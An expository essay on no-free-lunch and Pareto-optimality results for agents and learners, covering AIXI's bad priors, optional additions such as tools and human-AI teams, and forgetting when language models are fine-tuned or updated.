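An environment is computable if a computer program can simulate it. There are infinitely many computable environments, and no probability distribution can make them all equally likely, so we can't take a uniform average over them. We can still compare policies by dominance. A policy is *Pareto optimal* in a set of environments if no other policy dominates it there.

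### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every policy is Pareto optimal in the set of all computable environments. This includes the policy of doing nothing, so no addition to an agent can make it dominate one that does nothing.

The proof constructs an environment in which X+Y does worse than X. If X+Y does better than X somewhere, both must be able to reach some history after which they act differently. The new environment gives the observations and rewards of that history in order, whatever the agent does. If the agent then takes the action X would take, it gets a reward of 1 at every later step, and otherwise it gets 0 forever. Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments" because they favor X over other agents. They are computable even if X isn't, since the program only has to contain one history and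 one action.

Suppose an agent can press a left or a right button at each step. Agent X always presses left. Agent Y adds the rule "if a button gives no reward, switch to the other".

| Environment | Value of X | Value of X+Y |
|---|---|---|
| Left always pays 1, right always pays 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right always pays 1, left always pays 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The first press pays 0. If the second press is left, every press from then on pays 1, otherwise 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

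The third environment is X's buddy. X+Y presses left, gets nothing, switches to the right button and never receives a reward.

This is the strongest form of the claim that X+Y can't dominate X. It holds whatever probabilities the environments have, and it covers additions that the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't. For example, a memory that prevents repeated queries can't hurt in a search for the best value, but it hurts in an environment that rewards repeating a query. If Y is a sensor, the computable environments include some in which its readings are false.

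The losses can also be as large as the gains. In the example, the largest gain and the largest loss are both 0.9. In general, if two policies can first act differently at step $k$, their values can differ by at most the combined weight of step $k$ and all later steps. The difference reaches this limit in favour of X in the buddy environment, and in favour of X+Y if the two outcomes are exchanged. Hedge could keep its losses small in sequence prediction because a wrong prediction affects only one round, but here a single action can lose the agent all future reward.

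### Environments built around the policy

The argument is weak because the environment is chosen after both policies are known. The third environment in the table rewards an agent for sticking with a button that has just failed, and permanently ruins one that tries the other. Someone who knows that each button always gives the same reward can rule out this environment, and X+Y dominates X on the two that remain. Like the no-free-lunch theorem, the argument proves that X+Y does worse than X in some environment without showing that any such environment matters.

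Ruling out complicated environments doesn't rule out buddy environments. Leike and Hutter point out that a buddy environment needs only a finite number of internal states. If the policies first differ at step 10, twelve states are enough, one for each of the ten steps and two for the outcomes. To exclude such an environment, one has to know something about which actions lead to reward.

Some actions in real environments are irreversible, and an addition that makes a robot try new things could lead it to take one. But the actions X would have taken may also include an irreversible one. Judging which risk is greater requires knowledge of the environment.

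### AIXI and bad priors

If no policy dominates the others, one can still look for the policy with the best weighted average. In 2000 Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent for all computable environments. AIXI starts with a *prior*, which gives each environment a weight before the agent has observed anything. If $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates environment $\nu$, then $\nu$ has the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI is the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

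$$\sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, V(\nu, \pi),$$

where $V(\nu, \pi)$ is the value of $\pi$ in $\nu$. As the agent acts, it updates the weights by Bayes's rule. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense of this weighted average, and that no computer can run it exactly, because $K$ isn't computable.

Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but the theorem of 2015 showed that every other policy is too, so Pareto optimality is not a reason to prefer AIXI. Policies can still be compared by the weighted average, which depends on the programming language that determines the length of each program. The theory requires only a *universal machine*, which can run every program that any other computer can run.

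Leike and Hutter show that AIXI behaves very badly with some universal machines. Their construction starts with an ordinary prior and any computable policy, for example "always output 0". It adds a new environment that acts just as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward after the first departure from it. The new environment is made 100 times as likely as everything in the ordinary prior combined. Departing from the policy then has an expected value of at most 1/101, or about 0.0099, so AIXI follows the policy as long as the expected value of doing so is above 0.01. Following the policy never produces evidence against the new environment, because the observations are the same whether or not that environment is the real one.

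Leike and Hutter call this a "dogmatic prior". It still gives every computable environment some weight, so it meets the formal requirements. If the policy predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the others wrong, AIXI will be right a third of the time, while tossing a coin would be right half the time. A suitable prior can also bring the weighted average score of a policy that does nothing as close as one likes to the maximum.

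Stuart Armstrong's post *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* illustrates the problem with two environments, Heaven and Hell. In both, the output 0 earns a small reward. Any other output leads to high reward in Heaven and to none in Hell. If the prior makes Hell likely enough, the agent outputs 0 forever and never learns which environment it is in. Some readers objected that this isn't stupid, since an agent that is probably in Hell should be careful. Armstrong replied that Hell is likely here only because of the choice of programming language, which is a fair answer because the agent has no evidence for Hell.

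One remedy is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. But even with more exploration, no agent's value approaches the best possible value in every computable environment, as Lattimore and Hutter proved in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), though in some cases an agent can achieve this on average over time. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proves a long-run guarantee, up to a small margin, for an agent that predicts its own future rewards instead of modelling the environment.

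Such guarantees don't conflict with the result on Pareto optimality, because they compare the agent with the best it can still do after its past actions. Leike and Hutter note that an agent that has entered an inescapable trap can still count as optimal. In the discussion of Armstrong's post, one reader objected that an agent that eventually tries everything will also try something fatal. How much an agent should explore therefore depends on how likely such traps are, which again depends on the prior.

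### Favouring simple tasks

A prior can also replace the uniform average in search. The *universal distribution* gives each task $f$ a probability proportional to $2^{-K(f)}$, where $K(f)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs all the values of $f$. Running a sequence of coin tosses as a program on a universal machine produces roughly the same distribution. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, argue that this distribution is a natural choice if an unknown computer program generated the task.

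They prove that search methods no longer tie under this distribution if there are enough candidates. Their proof uses needle tasks, in which only one candidate is good. A short program can describe the task whose needle is the first candidate, however many candidates there are. But there are too few short programs to describe every needle task. With the mill's 100 million settings, at least one needle task needs a program of more than 25 bits. If 10 bits are enough for the task with the needle in first place, that task is at least 30,000 times as likely as the one that needs more than 25. The two tasks are shuffles of each other, and all methods tie only if such tasks are equally likely, so some method has an advantage here.

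The advantage is limited, however. Everitt and colleagues show that the expected number of queries needed to find the best candidate still grows in proportion to the number of candidates, whatever the method. This is again because of needle tasks, which are hard to search but easy to describe, since a program only has to give the needle's position. For the mill this takes about 27 bits plus a fixed overhead, while a typical task with 100 possible costs takes more than 600 million bits. The universal distribution therefore gives needle tasks a share of the probability that doesn't shrink to zero as the number of candidates grows. On these tasks every method has to query half the candidates on average. If needle tasks had a thousandth of the probability, the expected search at the mill would take at least 50,000 queries.

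Nobody knows the share for a realistic universal machine, and Everitt and colleagues stress that it may be very small. They also give a second proof, which simulates each computable method on every task to find its worst one. For a method with a 100-bit description, the guaranteed share of candidates is about $2^{-100}$. At the mill this guarantees far less than one query, so in practice it rules out nothing, and good methods may still be much faster than bad ones.

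The results for learning from examples are more favourable. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) first shows that, under a simplicity prior, some learning method does better than chance on inputs outside the training data. The method predicts 1 whenever every training output is 1, because the function that always gives 1 is simple enough to remain likely however large the problem becomes. Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak" because the improvement on chance is only slight.

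Their main result concerns a method that picks the simplest function that fits the training data. With $n$ inputs, of which a small proportion $\theta$ are in the training data, its error rate on the rest is at most roughly

$$\frac{2K(f)}{n\,\theta}.$$

Suppose there are a million inputs, the training data covers 10% of them, and a 1,000-bit program can describe the target function. The bound is then 2%, or about 3% with the constants that Lattimore and Hutter expect. For a function with no pattern, $K(f)$ is about $n$ bits, so the bound is above 100% and guarantees nothing.

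The training data also has to be spread across the possible inputs. In one example, the inputs are the 16 strings of four bits, and the correct output is the first bit. If the training data consists of the eight strings that begin with 0, the simplest function that fits is probably "always 0", which is wrong on all eight remaining inputs. Choosing the training inputs by coin toss usually avoids this.

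Neural networks are also biased towards simple functions, according to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023). But a bias towards simplicity doesn't let one method dominate another on the set of all tasks, because the dominance result holds regardless of how likely each task is.

### The choice of universal machine

Lattimore and Hutter call the preference for simplicity "universal" because it favours no particular class of structured problems. But how simple a problem is depends on the programming language used to describe it. In a language where the one-bit program "1" means "the best setting is number 83,417,206", that needle task is among the simplest. Ebtekar and colleagues concede that any prior can be presented as a preference for simplicity in some language.

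The standard reply is that any universal machine can run another's programs through a translator, so switching machines changes the length of a shortest program by at most the length of the translator. *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains that the priors from two machines differ by at most a constant factor, so researchers look for theorems that hold for every universal machine.

This is a good reply for prediction over a long time. Solomonoff induction, proposed by Ray Solomonoff in 1964, predicts a sequence by combining all programs, with more weight on shorter ones. If the loss on each outcome is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to it, a 1,000-bit translator between two machines adds at most 1,000 bits to the total loss, or 0.001 bits per prediction over a million predictions. But Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff induction* that the difference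 between two machines can be arbitrarily large for a single short sequence.

The reply fails for agents even when the translator is very short. In the dogmatic prior example, a 7-bit translator is enough to run the ordinary machine's programs on the bad machine. A predictor would therefore lose at most 7 bits, but AIXI may follow a bad policy forever. This is because an agent can avoid the actions that would correct its beliefs, whereas a predictor sees the next outcome whatever it predicted.

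Attempts to single out a natural universal machine haven't solved the problem. Leike and Hutter report that Markus Müller looked for a stable distribution over universal machines, based on how easily they simulate one another, and found that none exists. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that placing a further prior over all universal machines leads back to the same class of priors, so averaging over machines doesn't remove the need to choose one.

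Ebtekar and colleagues instead propose a machine with access to all the information the learner already has, which they call the learner's "information vantage point". A program is short on this machine if it takes little extra information to specify. Someone with a copy of *Hamlet* can specify the whole play with the words "text of *Hamlet*". They prove that the regret of Solomonoff induction on such a machine, compared with any other predictor, is at most a constant plus the information about the data that the other predictor contains and the vantage point lacks. Another predictor can therefore do much better only if it already contains information about the data that the learner doesn't have.

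This is a good reason not to worry about unnatural languages in prediction, because a learner has no access to a predictor that happens to contain the answers. But the result doesn't cover agents that choose their own observations, and it concerns an ideal that no computer can run.

Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains the success of the ideal predictor at all. In the long run, its predictions become correct on every computable sequence because it gives some weight to every computable hypothesis. Other ways of spreading weight over all these hypotheses give the same guarantee, so the guarantee does not justify favouring short programs.

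Sterkenburg presents an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that resembles the proof with buddy environments but applies to computable predictors, those that a computer can run. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence one bit at a time, always choosing a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. Because the predictor is computable, the sequence is too, so another computable predictor gets every bit right. Under the logarithmic score, the original predictor loses at least 1,000 bits over 1,000 rounds, while the other loses none. Modifying the original predictor to recognize this sequence would fix the failure, but the same construction would then give a new sequence on which the improved predictor fails.

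## Additions that a system can choose not to use

Someone who buys a calculator can still do sums in their head. The calculator is an *optional addition*, a Y that the system can leave unused, and so are advisers, search engines and most other tools. If X+Y can always ignore Y and act as X would have, it seems that X+Y never has to do worse than X. We can call this the superset argument, because X+Y can do everything X can do.

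### The superset argument

Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. On every task, X+Y can leave Y unused and do exactly what X would have done.
2. Having Y available costs nothing.
3. X+Y can tell, at little or no cost, which tasks Y helps with.
4. So X+Y does at least as well as X on every task, and better wherever Y helps.

Premise 1 is true of optional additions by definition, so the rest of the argument depends on the drawbacks of having Y and on how well the system selects when to use it.

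The essayist Gwern applies the argument to AI in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI only answers questions, as a navigation app does when it suggests a route, and people decide what to do with the answers. An agent AI also acts by itself. Gwern gives a "trivial proof" that agents match or exceed tools. An agent can act as a tool by only communicating, so it does equally well where other actions don't help and can do better where they do.

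Gwern sets two conditions. The agent needs enough data to learn to stop acting where actions are unhelpful. Where actions are helpful, it needs a long enough future to gain more from them than it lost while finding out that they help.

These conditions are weaker than premise 3, and they don't support a claim about every task. Suppose an agent loses 5 points by trying an action and, if the action works, gains an extra point at each of the next 100 steps. Trying it is worthwhile if it has more than a 5% chance of working. But on the tasks where it doesn't work, the agent ends up 5 points behind a tool AI that never tried. In the environments Leike and Hutter constructed, an agent can lose all its future reward by trying an action once.

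Having Y available can also make a system worse, even if Y never changes a decision. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer approves every trade but accounts for half of the delay in each decision, no improvement to the program can make the whole system more than twice as fast.

### Bundling specialised programs

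*No free lunch theorem is irrelevant*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a version of the superset argument against the claim that the theorem makes general AI impossible. It suggests that if a general program does worse than specialised ones, we could increase the budget and collect all the specialised programs into one big program.

Premise 3 is easy to satisfy here because a chess position looks nothing like a protein, so the big program can select which of its parts to run from the input. The no-free-lunch theorem is no obstacle either because, as McDermott points out, the theorem applies to methods compared on a single search space, meaning one fixed set of candidates. A program's success at planning delivery routes is therefore no reason to expect it to fail at fitting formulas to data, where the candidates are formulas instead of routes.

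Bundling requires more resources. One reply to the post points out that a chess program can gain an advantage over a general game-playing program with the same computing power by storing a table of good opening moves. A general program could work out the same table after learning the rules, but no program can store tables for all possible games. The post's author answers that such preparation is just another resource. That is a good answer when resources can grow. But if storage is fixed, each new table eventually has to replace an old one, so the program gets worse at one game as it gets better at another.

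### Choosing between methods on the same candidates

It is harder to tell when Y helps if the tasks look alike. In the example with three candidates, X queries a and then b. Let Y be the option of querying c instead of b. The first query returns 0 on both 001 and 010, so X+Y has the same information on both tasks when it has to choose. If it uses Y, it fails on 010, and if it doesn't, it fails on 001. Someone who already knew the task could succeed on 7 of the 8 tasks. Without that knowledge, every rule for choosing succeeds on 6, the same number as X.

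A system that chooses between search methods is itself a search method, so the no-free-lunch theorems cover it too. Being able to use a method doesn't help on a task where the system can't tell that it should.

In *Algorithm Selection for Combinatorial Search Problems*, Kotthoff (2012) makes the same point about programs that pick a solver for each problem. Yet most of the programs Kotthoff surveyed improved performance across a range of problems.

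They could do this because they examine each problem before choosing. In a satisfiability problem, for example, the whole list of clauses is available from the start, so a selector can use the number of clauses per variable to predict which solver will be fastest. The theorem leaves out this kind of outside information. Kotthoff also notes that some solvers are the best choice on far more problems than others, which makes past results useful. But the selector fails if its training problems are unrepresentative or the features it measures don't distinguish one kind of problem from another. Making the choice also takes time. The designers of one successful selector used a simple statistical model because models that needed more computation didn't improve its predictions enough to justify the added time.

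A *hyper-heuristic* searches for a good search method, usually by testing many on a sample of problems. The candidates here are methods, and a method's value is how well it does on the sample. Poli and Graff (2009), in *There Is a Free Lunch for Hyper-Heuristics, Genetic Programming and Computer Scientists*, proved that hyper-heuristics have a free lunch in some practical situations. As McDermott explains the argument, the sample has to be small for the search to be practical, so the resulting set of tasks can't be closed under permutation.

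For instance, if ten methods get ten different scores on a problem, a closed set has to contain all 3,628,800 ways of distributing those scores among the methods. A few dozen sample problems can't produce them all, so some hyper-heuristics can be better than others on average. But as with other sets that aren't closed, this doesn't show which ones are better.

### Combining two predictors

A diagnostic program is an optional addition because the doctor using it can ignore its advice. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves a theorem about such pairs of a human and an AI. Despite its name, the theorem does not follow from those of Wolpert and Macready. It involves no search and no average over tasks, and it doesn't imply that gains and losses are equal.

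The theorem concerns two or more predictors that each give a probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. Each is *calibrated*, which means that when it gives a probability of 80%, the answer is yes in 80% of those cases. A rule then uses only these probabilities, without randomness, to choose a single yes or no. Its score is the share of answers it gets right.

Peng and colleagues call a rule "reliable" if it is never less accurate than the least accurate predictor, whatever the cases are like. They prove that a reliable rule must always follow the same predictor, except that it may follow another one that gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. If the usual predictor gives exactly 50%, the rule may choose either answer but must always choose the same one. So averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and following the most confident predictor are all less accurate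 than every predictor in some situations.

The proof shows how to construct such a situation for any rule that breaks this condition. One such rule averages the two probabilities and diagnoses illness if the result is above 50%. Suppose a clinic has 11 patients in three groups, P, Q and R. The doctor can't distinguish P from Q. Together these groups have 10 patients, 8 of whom are ill, so the doctor gives each of them an 80% probability of illness. The program can't distinguish P from R. Together these have 3 patients, 1 of whom is ill, so the program gives each of them 33%.

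| Group | Patients | Truth | Doctor | Program | Average | Diagnosis under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | Healthy | 80% | 33% | 57% | Ill (wrong) |
| Q | 8 | Ill | 80% | 100% | 90% | Ill |
| R | 1 | Ill | 100% | 33% | 67% | Ill |

The rule makes 2 mistakes, both in group P. The doctor alone makes the same 2 mistakes, and the program alone makes only 1, in group R. A second clinic could be identical except that the doctor and the program swap roles. Over all 22 patients in the two clinics, the doctor and the program would then make 3 mistakes each and the rule would make 4, so the combination would be less accurate than either alone.

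Treating patients with probabilities of 80% and 33% as healthy would fix the rule for this example, but not in general. Suppose instead that P has 4 ill patients, Q has 1 healthy patient and R has 8 healthy patients. The doctor and the program still give everyone in P probabilities of 80% and 33%, so the new rule would treat all 4 ill patients as healthy. Calibration determines how often each predictor is right overall, but not which one is right when they disagree.

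If X is the doctor, the theorem allows only one kind of rule that never makes X+Y worse: the doctor decides, and the program overrules the doctor only when it is certain. In the two clinics, this rule corrects the doctor's mistake about the patient in group R of the second clinic and changes no other decision, so the number of mistakes falls from 3 to 2.

A program that overrules a doctor when it is 95% sure can still make the diagnoses worse. Suppose it gives 100 patients a 95% chance of being ill, and 95 of them are. If the doctor disagrees only about the 5 healthy patients, the program is wrong every time it overrules the doctor. But the harm can't exceed 5 patients in 100, and this limit shrinks as the program's confidence approaches certainty.

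The theorem's conditions also leave several ways around it. Tossing a coin to decide which of the two predictors to follow gives an expected accuracy halfway between theirs, which is never below the worse predictor's or above the better one's. Peng and colleagues note that if the score is squared error, averaging the two predictors' probabilities also never does worse than the worse predictor.

Larger gains are possible if the predictors' mistakes are independent. For example, three independent jurors who are each right 70% of the time reach the right verdict by majority vote 78% of the time. The combination can also learn from past cases which predictor to trust when they disagree, as methods with small regret do with advisers.

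### People working with programs

A typical human-AI experiment, in which a person sees a program's probability and then decides, guarantees neither independence nor a record of past disagreements. Peng and colleagues cite several laboratory studies in which the combination was usually no better than the best of its parts. They also cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that most studies of human-AI collaboration don't show *complementarity*, where the combination outperforms both the person and the AI system. Human biases may explain part of this, but the theorem shows that the problem would remain without them.

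A program can help a person even when the two lack complementarity. If a doctor is right 70% of the time, a program 90%, and the doctor using the program 80%, there is no complementarity because the program does better alone, but the doctor has still become much more accurate. The combination is worse than the original system only if the program is the original system and the doctor is the addition.

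This can change over time, as it did in "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. In Gwern's account, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used programs to check for blunders. During the late 1990s and early 2000s, players increasingly left the moves to the program, but still won many games by choosing well among its suggestions. From about 2007, human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, decided more and more games. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings before the game.

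A player could always accept the program's first choice, so the player was an optional addition to the program. As programs improved, players became less able to recognize positions in which the program's choice was wrong. Gwern adds that people who rely on a program may also lose the skill needed to correct it.

### Language models that can call tools

A language model can call a tool, such as a calculator or a search engine, by writing a request in a set format. Another program runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model is working from. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured the downside of this arrangement, which they call the "tool-use tax".

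They tested three models from 2025 on school mathematics problems, most of which contained material that was on topic but didn't help to solve the problem. To separate the drawbacks of tool use from its benefits, they added its parts one at a time. First, each model reasoned in writing without tools. Next, it received instructions in the format for tool use, but no tool. Then it could make calls, but they returned nothing useful. Finally, it had a working calculator. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

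| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 85.4 | 91.4 | 90.7 |
| Tool format, no tool | 84.8 | 78.6 | 86.8 |
| Calls return nothing useful | 30.6 | 50.9 | 48.8 |
| Working calculator | 52.1 | 75.8 | 76.6 |
| Perfect choice between the calculator and no tools | 90.1 | 94.2 | 92.9 |

The calculator's results raised accuracy by 21 to 28 percentage points, but the format and calling procedure lowered it by 40 to 55. Even when Zhang and colleagues replaced the calculator's output with the correct final answer, GPT-4.1-mini solved only 82.2% of the problems, fewer than it solved without tools.

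The last row of the table follows from their counts of problems that a model got wrong both with and without the calculator. If each model had used the calculator only on the problems where it helped, and otherwise worked as if it had no tools, it would have gained 2 to 5 points. The superset argument is therefore correct about what was possible, but in practice the models lost 14 to 33 points.

The possible gain was so small partly because the models rarely needed a calculator for these problems. Of the problems that a model solved with a working calculator but not with useless calls, it could solve 90% to 95% without any tools. On a second set of questions, which required combining facts from several passages, the tools lowered scores by only 0.6 to 2.5 points.

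For all three models, the gap was larger on the original mathematics problems, which had no distractions, than on average over all versions. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, solved 93.2% of the original problems without tools and 75.4% with the calculator. These results are evidence against Zhang and colleagues' explanation that the distracting material causes the gap.

They then trained a small program to decide, whenever a model was about to answer, whether to make it take another step with the tool. The program and an instruction to reflect after each calculation together raised Qwen3-4B's score on the test problems from 50.6% to 74.9%, still below the 82.6% it scored without tools.

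Tools are more useful when the model lacks the information it needs. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to describe 500 people, places and other subjects taken from real conversations, with and without a web search. The table gives factual accuracy scores, from 0 to 1, for four of the models.

| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Decides for itself | Best choice in hindsight |
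|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.94 |

None of the seven models had a lower average score when search was optional than when it had no search tool. But the averages hide losses on individual questions. When GPT-OSS-120B had to search every time, 154 of its 350 weaker answers improved, while 48 of its 150 best answers got worse. When search was optional, its use varied widely, from Llama3.2-3B, which searched on every question, to Mistral3.1-24B, which never searched.

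The hindsight column is an upper limit because it uses the better of two answers after both are known. GPT-5.5's answers vary randomly between attempts, so some of its apparent benefit would remain even if the search tool did nothing.

An optional tool can also make a system much worse. Given math problems with large numbers, Llama3.2-3B called a calculator on 97% of them and solved only 2%. When Wu and colleagues allowed calls on only 20% of the problems, it solved 14%. The calculator was accurate, but the model often failed to use its results properly.

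Premise 3 requires the system to identify when a tool will help, and Wu and colleagues found that models' own statements about whether they need help are unreliable. They therefore trained small classifiers on the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a question. The classifiers could often predict whether the model would fail without help. Predicting whether calling the tool would improve the answer was much harder, since that also depends on what the tool returns and how the model uses it.

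Mistral3.1-24B's score rose from 0.70 to 0.79 when the classifier for need decided which questions to search on. On the mathematics problems with large numbers, the same approach lowered that model's score from 0.51 to 0.43, because a model can need help with a problem without benefiting from the calculator.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, found similar signals in six models. Their benchmark contains easy tasks that models can usually solve without tools, such as small multiplications, and hard ones they almost never can, such as questions about invented events. By default the models called tools far too often. For example, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

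Telling the models to use tools sparingly didn't solve the problem, because they also stopped making calls they needed. For one model, each call saved per task lowered accuracy by 17 points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones. Asking models to reason first about whether they needed a tool had mixed results. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it described the calls it intended to make but didn't make them.

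Yet before the model wrote anything, a simple classifier could predict from its activations whether it would need a tool. Given one task that required a tool and one that didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Sun and colleagues used its prediction to begin the model's answer with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question". This reduced tool calls by 38% and took less than a thousandth of a second per task, but it also reduced accuracy by 1.7%.

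Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that an agent should call a tool only when it can't solve the task reliably by its own reasoning. They acknowledge that the agent can't observe this directly. It has to estimate its chance of success and call a tool when the estimate is below a threshold, so it will sometimes choose wrongly.

Wang and colleagues also see long-term harm in unnecessary tool calls. An agent that learns from experience but always hands a certain kind of problem to a tool gets no practice at solving it alone. They argue this from their definitions and don't measure the effect. If they are right, an optional addition can gradually weaken premise 1. The agent can still set the tool aside, but it will be less skilled than it would have become without the tool.

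## Additions trained into an AI model

Further training changes a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds to every input. Such training is a *built-in addition*, meaning the model can't switch it off for a question where it does harm. The same is true of a larger network, more training data or a newly taught skill. X+Y can therefore no longer do just what X would have done, and training on one task can make a model worse at another.

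### How training causes losses

A tiny model illustrates two of the causes. Its input is a pair of numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and its output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. In task A the input is (1, 0) and the correct output is 1. In task B the input is (1, 1) and the correct output is 0. The model starts with weights of 1 and 0, so it gets A right but outputs 1 instead of 0 on B.

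Now someone trains it on B alone. Both inputs are 1, so the usual method lowers both weights equally, until they reach 0.5 and −0.5. The output on B is then 0, as it should be, but the output on A has fallen to 0.5, because it depends on a weight that training lowered.

This loss was avoidable. Weights of 1 and −1 give the correct output on both tasks, and training on A and B together would have found them. But a model with only the weight $w_1$ couldn't do both tasks, because A requires a weight of 1 and B requires 0. A larger model fixes this lack of capacity.

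Losses can also come from a change in how the model answers. A model that has learned to reply in code may still know a fact but fail a test question about it that accepts only the letters A to D.

None of these losses follows from the no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose training changes a model's answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" from Sydney to Canberra. The theorem averages over all possible answer keys, and the offsetting loss occurs under the keys where the answer is Sydney. The theorem doesn't require the model to forget the capital of France. Whether the model forgets depends on its size, its training data and the training method, all of which engineers can change.

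### Forgetting after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on narrower data. Researchers call a severe loss of earlier abilities "catastrophic forgetting".

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after further training in almost 30 cases, using 12 benchmarks. It counted individual questions instead of comparing average scores, because remembering one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. It also corrected for luck, since a model that guesses on four-option questions both times will go from right to wrong on about 19% of them without forgetting anything.

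The table summarizes their results. A base model is one that has learned only to continue text. "Gains" are questions that a model got wrong before the training and right afterwards.

| Further training | Forgetting | Gains |
|---|---|---|
| Large amounts of code or mathematics | Low to moderate | Limited |
| Following instructions | Low to moderate, highest for culture and knowledge | Moderate, mainly in mathematics |
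| Reasoning, from a base model | Mostly low, but large for culture | Moderate to large in mathematics and logic |
| Reasoning, from an instruction-trained model, with little data | Low | Low |
| Reasoning, from an instruction-trained model, with much data | Mixed | Mixed |

Some of these changes concern style more than knowledge. After training on code, some models put their answers inside a program, or gave a number where the test required a letter. By contrast, instruction training helped models use knowledge they already had.

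The breadth of the training data also seemed to matter. The OpenThinker models, trained on a broad mix of problems, showed low to moderate forgetting and moderate gains, while the OpenCodeReasoner models, trained on narrower data, showed much more forgetting and little gain. This suggests that training on many tasks together can help with other tasks, but the models also differed in other ways.

The training method makes a large difference. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce sample answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and gets a reward for the correct ones. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, used both methods to train a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They tried dozens of settings to compare models that did equally well on the new task.

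Scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed after reinforcement learning but fell substantially after supervised fine-tuning, most of all when the training was on mathematics. If a gain on the new task always caused the same loss on other tasks, scores would have fallen equally under both methods.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each method moves the model from its original behaviour. A new task usually has many good solutions. Reinforcement learning strengthens correct answers that the model already gives some of the time, while training on sample answers can move it towards quite different ones.

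They tested this on a small network that had learned to recognize clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. For an image of an even digit, any even digit counted as a correct label, so they could choose the correct labels closest to what the network already tended to output. With those labels, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

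The distance between the old and new behaviour on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in the language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but finds a correlation of only 0.52 between distance and forgetting. In a straight-line fit, distance would account for about 27% of the variation, so it is probably only part of the explanation.

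According to *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026), training a model on sample answers for a new task can make it forget earlier tasks, even when all the answers are correct. The model learns which wording the new task prefers as well as which answers are right, and this can change how it separates right answers from wrong ones on earlier tasks. The paper proves this only for a simple model that gives one-word answers.

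### Newer versions that do worse on some questions

Companies regularly replace a model with a newer version that has a higher average score. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) covers five such updates, including Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and answered without an extended reasoning phase. The table gives the range across the five updates.

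| Benchmark | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Formerly right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | −0.6 to +14.2 | 25–29% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | +1.1 to +7.6 | 29–47% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1 to +35.6 | 3–24% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | +1.8 to +32.0 | 5–55% |
| HumanEval (programming) | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10–25% |
| MBPP (programming) | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10–14% |

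Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons, but every update turned some right answers into wrong ones on every benchmark. For example, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

Whether a newer model dominates an older one therefore depends on what counts as a task. Gemma 2 scores higher than Gemma 1.1 on all six benchmarks, so it dominates if each benchmark is one task. If each question is a separate task, it doesn't dominate, because it gets some questions wrong that Gemma 1.1 got right.

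Sheng and Lu used one answer per question, so some of these losses may be due to chance. On GPQA, for example, the models scored close to the 25% that guessing would give. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) addressed this by asking models each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times, and counted a question as better or worse only if the change was larger than the estimated random error.

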